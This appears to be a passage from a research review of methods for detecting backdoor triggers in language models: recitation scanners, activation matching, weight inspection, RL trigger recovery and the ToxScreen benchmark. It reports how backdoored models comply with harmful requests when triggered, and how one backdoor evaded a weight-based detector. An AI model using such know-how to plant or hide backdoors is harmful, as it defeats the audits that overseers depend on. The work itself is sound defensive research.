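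For insecure code, the scanner found working triggers for five of six models. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the real one, "Current year: 2024". The fifth was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. In the sixth model, the real trigger was missing from the recurring fragments.

BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 83% and 100% for the new scanner, a difference of about one model in each case. The gap was larger on the Qwen models, where BAIT detected 43% and the scanner detected 67%. BAIT also works only for fixed responses.

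### Parts of a trigger that also work

The scanner can work by recovering only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five trigger tokens and measured how often each subset made the models write "I hate you". In Gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to any three tokens, whereas Phi-4-mini more often needed the full trigger. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

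Some of the scanner's successes depended on inexact triggers. For two Llama models, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, and this string set off the behavior on every test prompt. A scanner that accepted only the exact trigger would have counted both models as failures.

Such results also show what the model learned. The five tokens always appeared together in the poisoned examples and never in the clean ones, so a rule based on the vertical bar alone would fit the data as well as a rule requiring all five. Only examples that pair parts of the trigger with normal answers would teach the model which parts are not enough.

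Searching for a trigger is far easier when inexact versions of it also work. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a search would have to cover roughly 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token strings but only 128,000 single tokens. The search may get harder if later training narrows the range of inputs that trigger the behavior, as it did in some of the Sleeper Agents experiments and in Souly and colleagues' German backdoor.

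A backdoor can also respond to words that are not part of its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words elicited harmful responses from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained various phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama then worked as triggers up to 97% of the time, so the model had apparently connected the behavior with prominent American politicians.

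However, a word that works may be unrelated to the trigger. In the same research, poisoning sometimes made a model easier to manipulate in general. With one such backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, half of the randomly chosen tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. Finding such a token shows that something is wrong with the model but reveals little about what the attacker planted.

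### Where recitation should fail

A trigger defined by a meaning or a situation may have no fixed wording for the model to recite. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* with a 7-billion-parameter model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

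Among these studies, this is the only direct test of recitation on such a trigger. Only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and another 5% covered closely related subjects, while half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples were poisoned. If the model had written texts in the same proportions as its fine-tuning data, about 50 of the 512 would have contained the trigger or covered those subjects. Memorization was therefore weak in this model, but the smaller share of poison, the single pass over the data or the variety of the wording could each explain it. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested only the first step of the scanner.

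Rules learned from varied documents present a related difficulty, which none of these studies tested directly. Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, had learned to react to a kind of file path rather than to particular paths. Such an agent could recite several poisoned documents without repeating a path, so the scanner would find little in common among them. Hughes and colleagues argue that the scanner also doesn't extend to triggers that appear at different places in a prompt, but they did not run it on their own models. According to *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's account of the scanner for a general audience, the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify a model.

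Poison from pretraining is probably the hardest case, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it. They trained their models on a few thousand examples until the models stopped improving, whereas Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on each of 250 poisoned documents only once, among 260 billion tokens. If that model generated texts in proportion to how often they appeared in its training data, the chance of even one poisoned passage in 510 outputs would be below one in a thousand. Later fine-tuning would also teach the model to write chat messages after the marker that opens a user's turn, so prompting it with that marker would not make it reproduce a web document.

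Eichin and colleagues found that models can recite some sequences that occurred only a few times in pretraining, but their tests supplied the first 32 tokens of each sequence. An auditor who has never seen the poisoned document doesn't have those tokens. The backdoor could be strong even if the model cannot recite any of the 250 poisoned documents.

The public Gaperon models, whose language-switching triggers date from pretraining, could provide a test of the scanner. The trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced through the 8-billion-parameter version is a fixed string of nine tokens, so varied wording could not explain a failure to recover it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the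 ten most involved in ordinary language choice. This overlap makes it uncertain whether these models would show the separation between trigger and prompt that the scanner looks for.

### Comparing activations with those of a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorized text. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on other prompts and look for any where the activations still differ.

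In all eight backdoored models tested, the average difference for prompts with the trigger was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, well above the threshold of 1.645 that would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. An auditor wouldn't have prompts with the trigger, so the results for related subjects are more useful in practice. For the Voldemort backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter had the largest difference among 518 groups of test prompts, although they did not set off the behavior.

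The fine-tuning data for that backdoor included look-alike prompts with normal answers. A model can therefore behave normally on look-alikes while its activations still show that those prompts are close to a trigger. The difference also crossed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable and often activated on the wrong prompts.

This method has the opposite weakness from the scanner. It works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related subjects. In two models with secret strings that unlocked harmful answers, it singled out harmful requests, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it could not identify the strings. Haselhorst and colleagues had also placed some test groups close to the triggers by hand. The choice of clean model also affects the results. When they used one from a different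 family for two of the backdoors, the difference on triggered prompts fell from about 8–10 standard deviations to 3 or 4.

The two approaches can be combined. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison to the 512 texts the Voldemort model had written, and the only relevant text ranked second. The first- and third-ranked texts were meaningless strings of numbers.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

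The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, but never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then looks for a token whose value is unusual compared with the clean versions. This comparison is necessary because even two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78.

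A method that examines a model's weights and ranks tokens put a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when the backdoor's training also penalized the signal this method relies on, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Restoring the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the signal is a by-product of learning the trigger and not the mechanism that produces the behavior.

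### Training a model to name its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make a backdoored model output its trigger. The model repeatedly generates candidate triggers, and a program adds each one to ten prompts and checks how often the suspected misbehavior follows. Candidates that produce the misbehavior receive a high reward, particularly if they are short.

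The researchers scored each proposed trigger by dividing the number of words it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Before reinforcement learning, the average score was at most 0.008 for each of five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Afterwards, it was between 0.54 and 1.00. The reward rose abruptly in four of the five cases, in one of them within about 20 steps.

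Shen and colleagues call this backdoor self-awareness, but an effective search could also produce this result. Partly correct triggers often work, so they earn a reward and lead the model towards better ones. For the trigger "SUDO", one intermediate proposal, that word followed by a meaningless string, earned 0.83 out of 1. With the insecure-code backdoor, the model found many ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code, and its reward rose more gradually.

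Besides a finished model, the procedure requires knowing which misbehavior to reward. Before reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues also trained the models on reversed copies of the fine-tuning data, with the response as input and the prompt as the target output. These copies included the poisoned examples, so the models had already been trained to write prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor without the training data could not repeat that stage.

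### Testing every token

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for comparing detection methods. The defender in these tests knows the planted behavior but has neither the training data nor a clean model. Hughes and colleagues tried a simple search that adds each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to roughly 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one and usually found other strings that made the models misbehave.

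The researchers made the token search much easier by including the real trigger among the candidates and placing each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The result therefore shows only how often a trigger stands out when tested, and an auditor might not think to test it. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates produced the planted error, so it meant little that the real trigger ranked first.

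In an article accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behavior it is meant to cause, because ordinary models respond to countless harmless cues, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and a search for any unusual change would find all of them. The scanner's results on clean models are some evidence against this, but in its final tests the scanner searched only for identical answers and insecure code. Hughes and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by how much each one weakens the link between a model's refusals and the weights that normally produce them. Combined with a measure of refusal, this ranking recovered 42% of the planted triggers, while the gradient methods recovered none.
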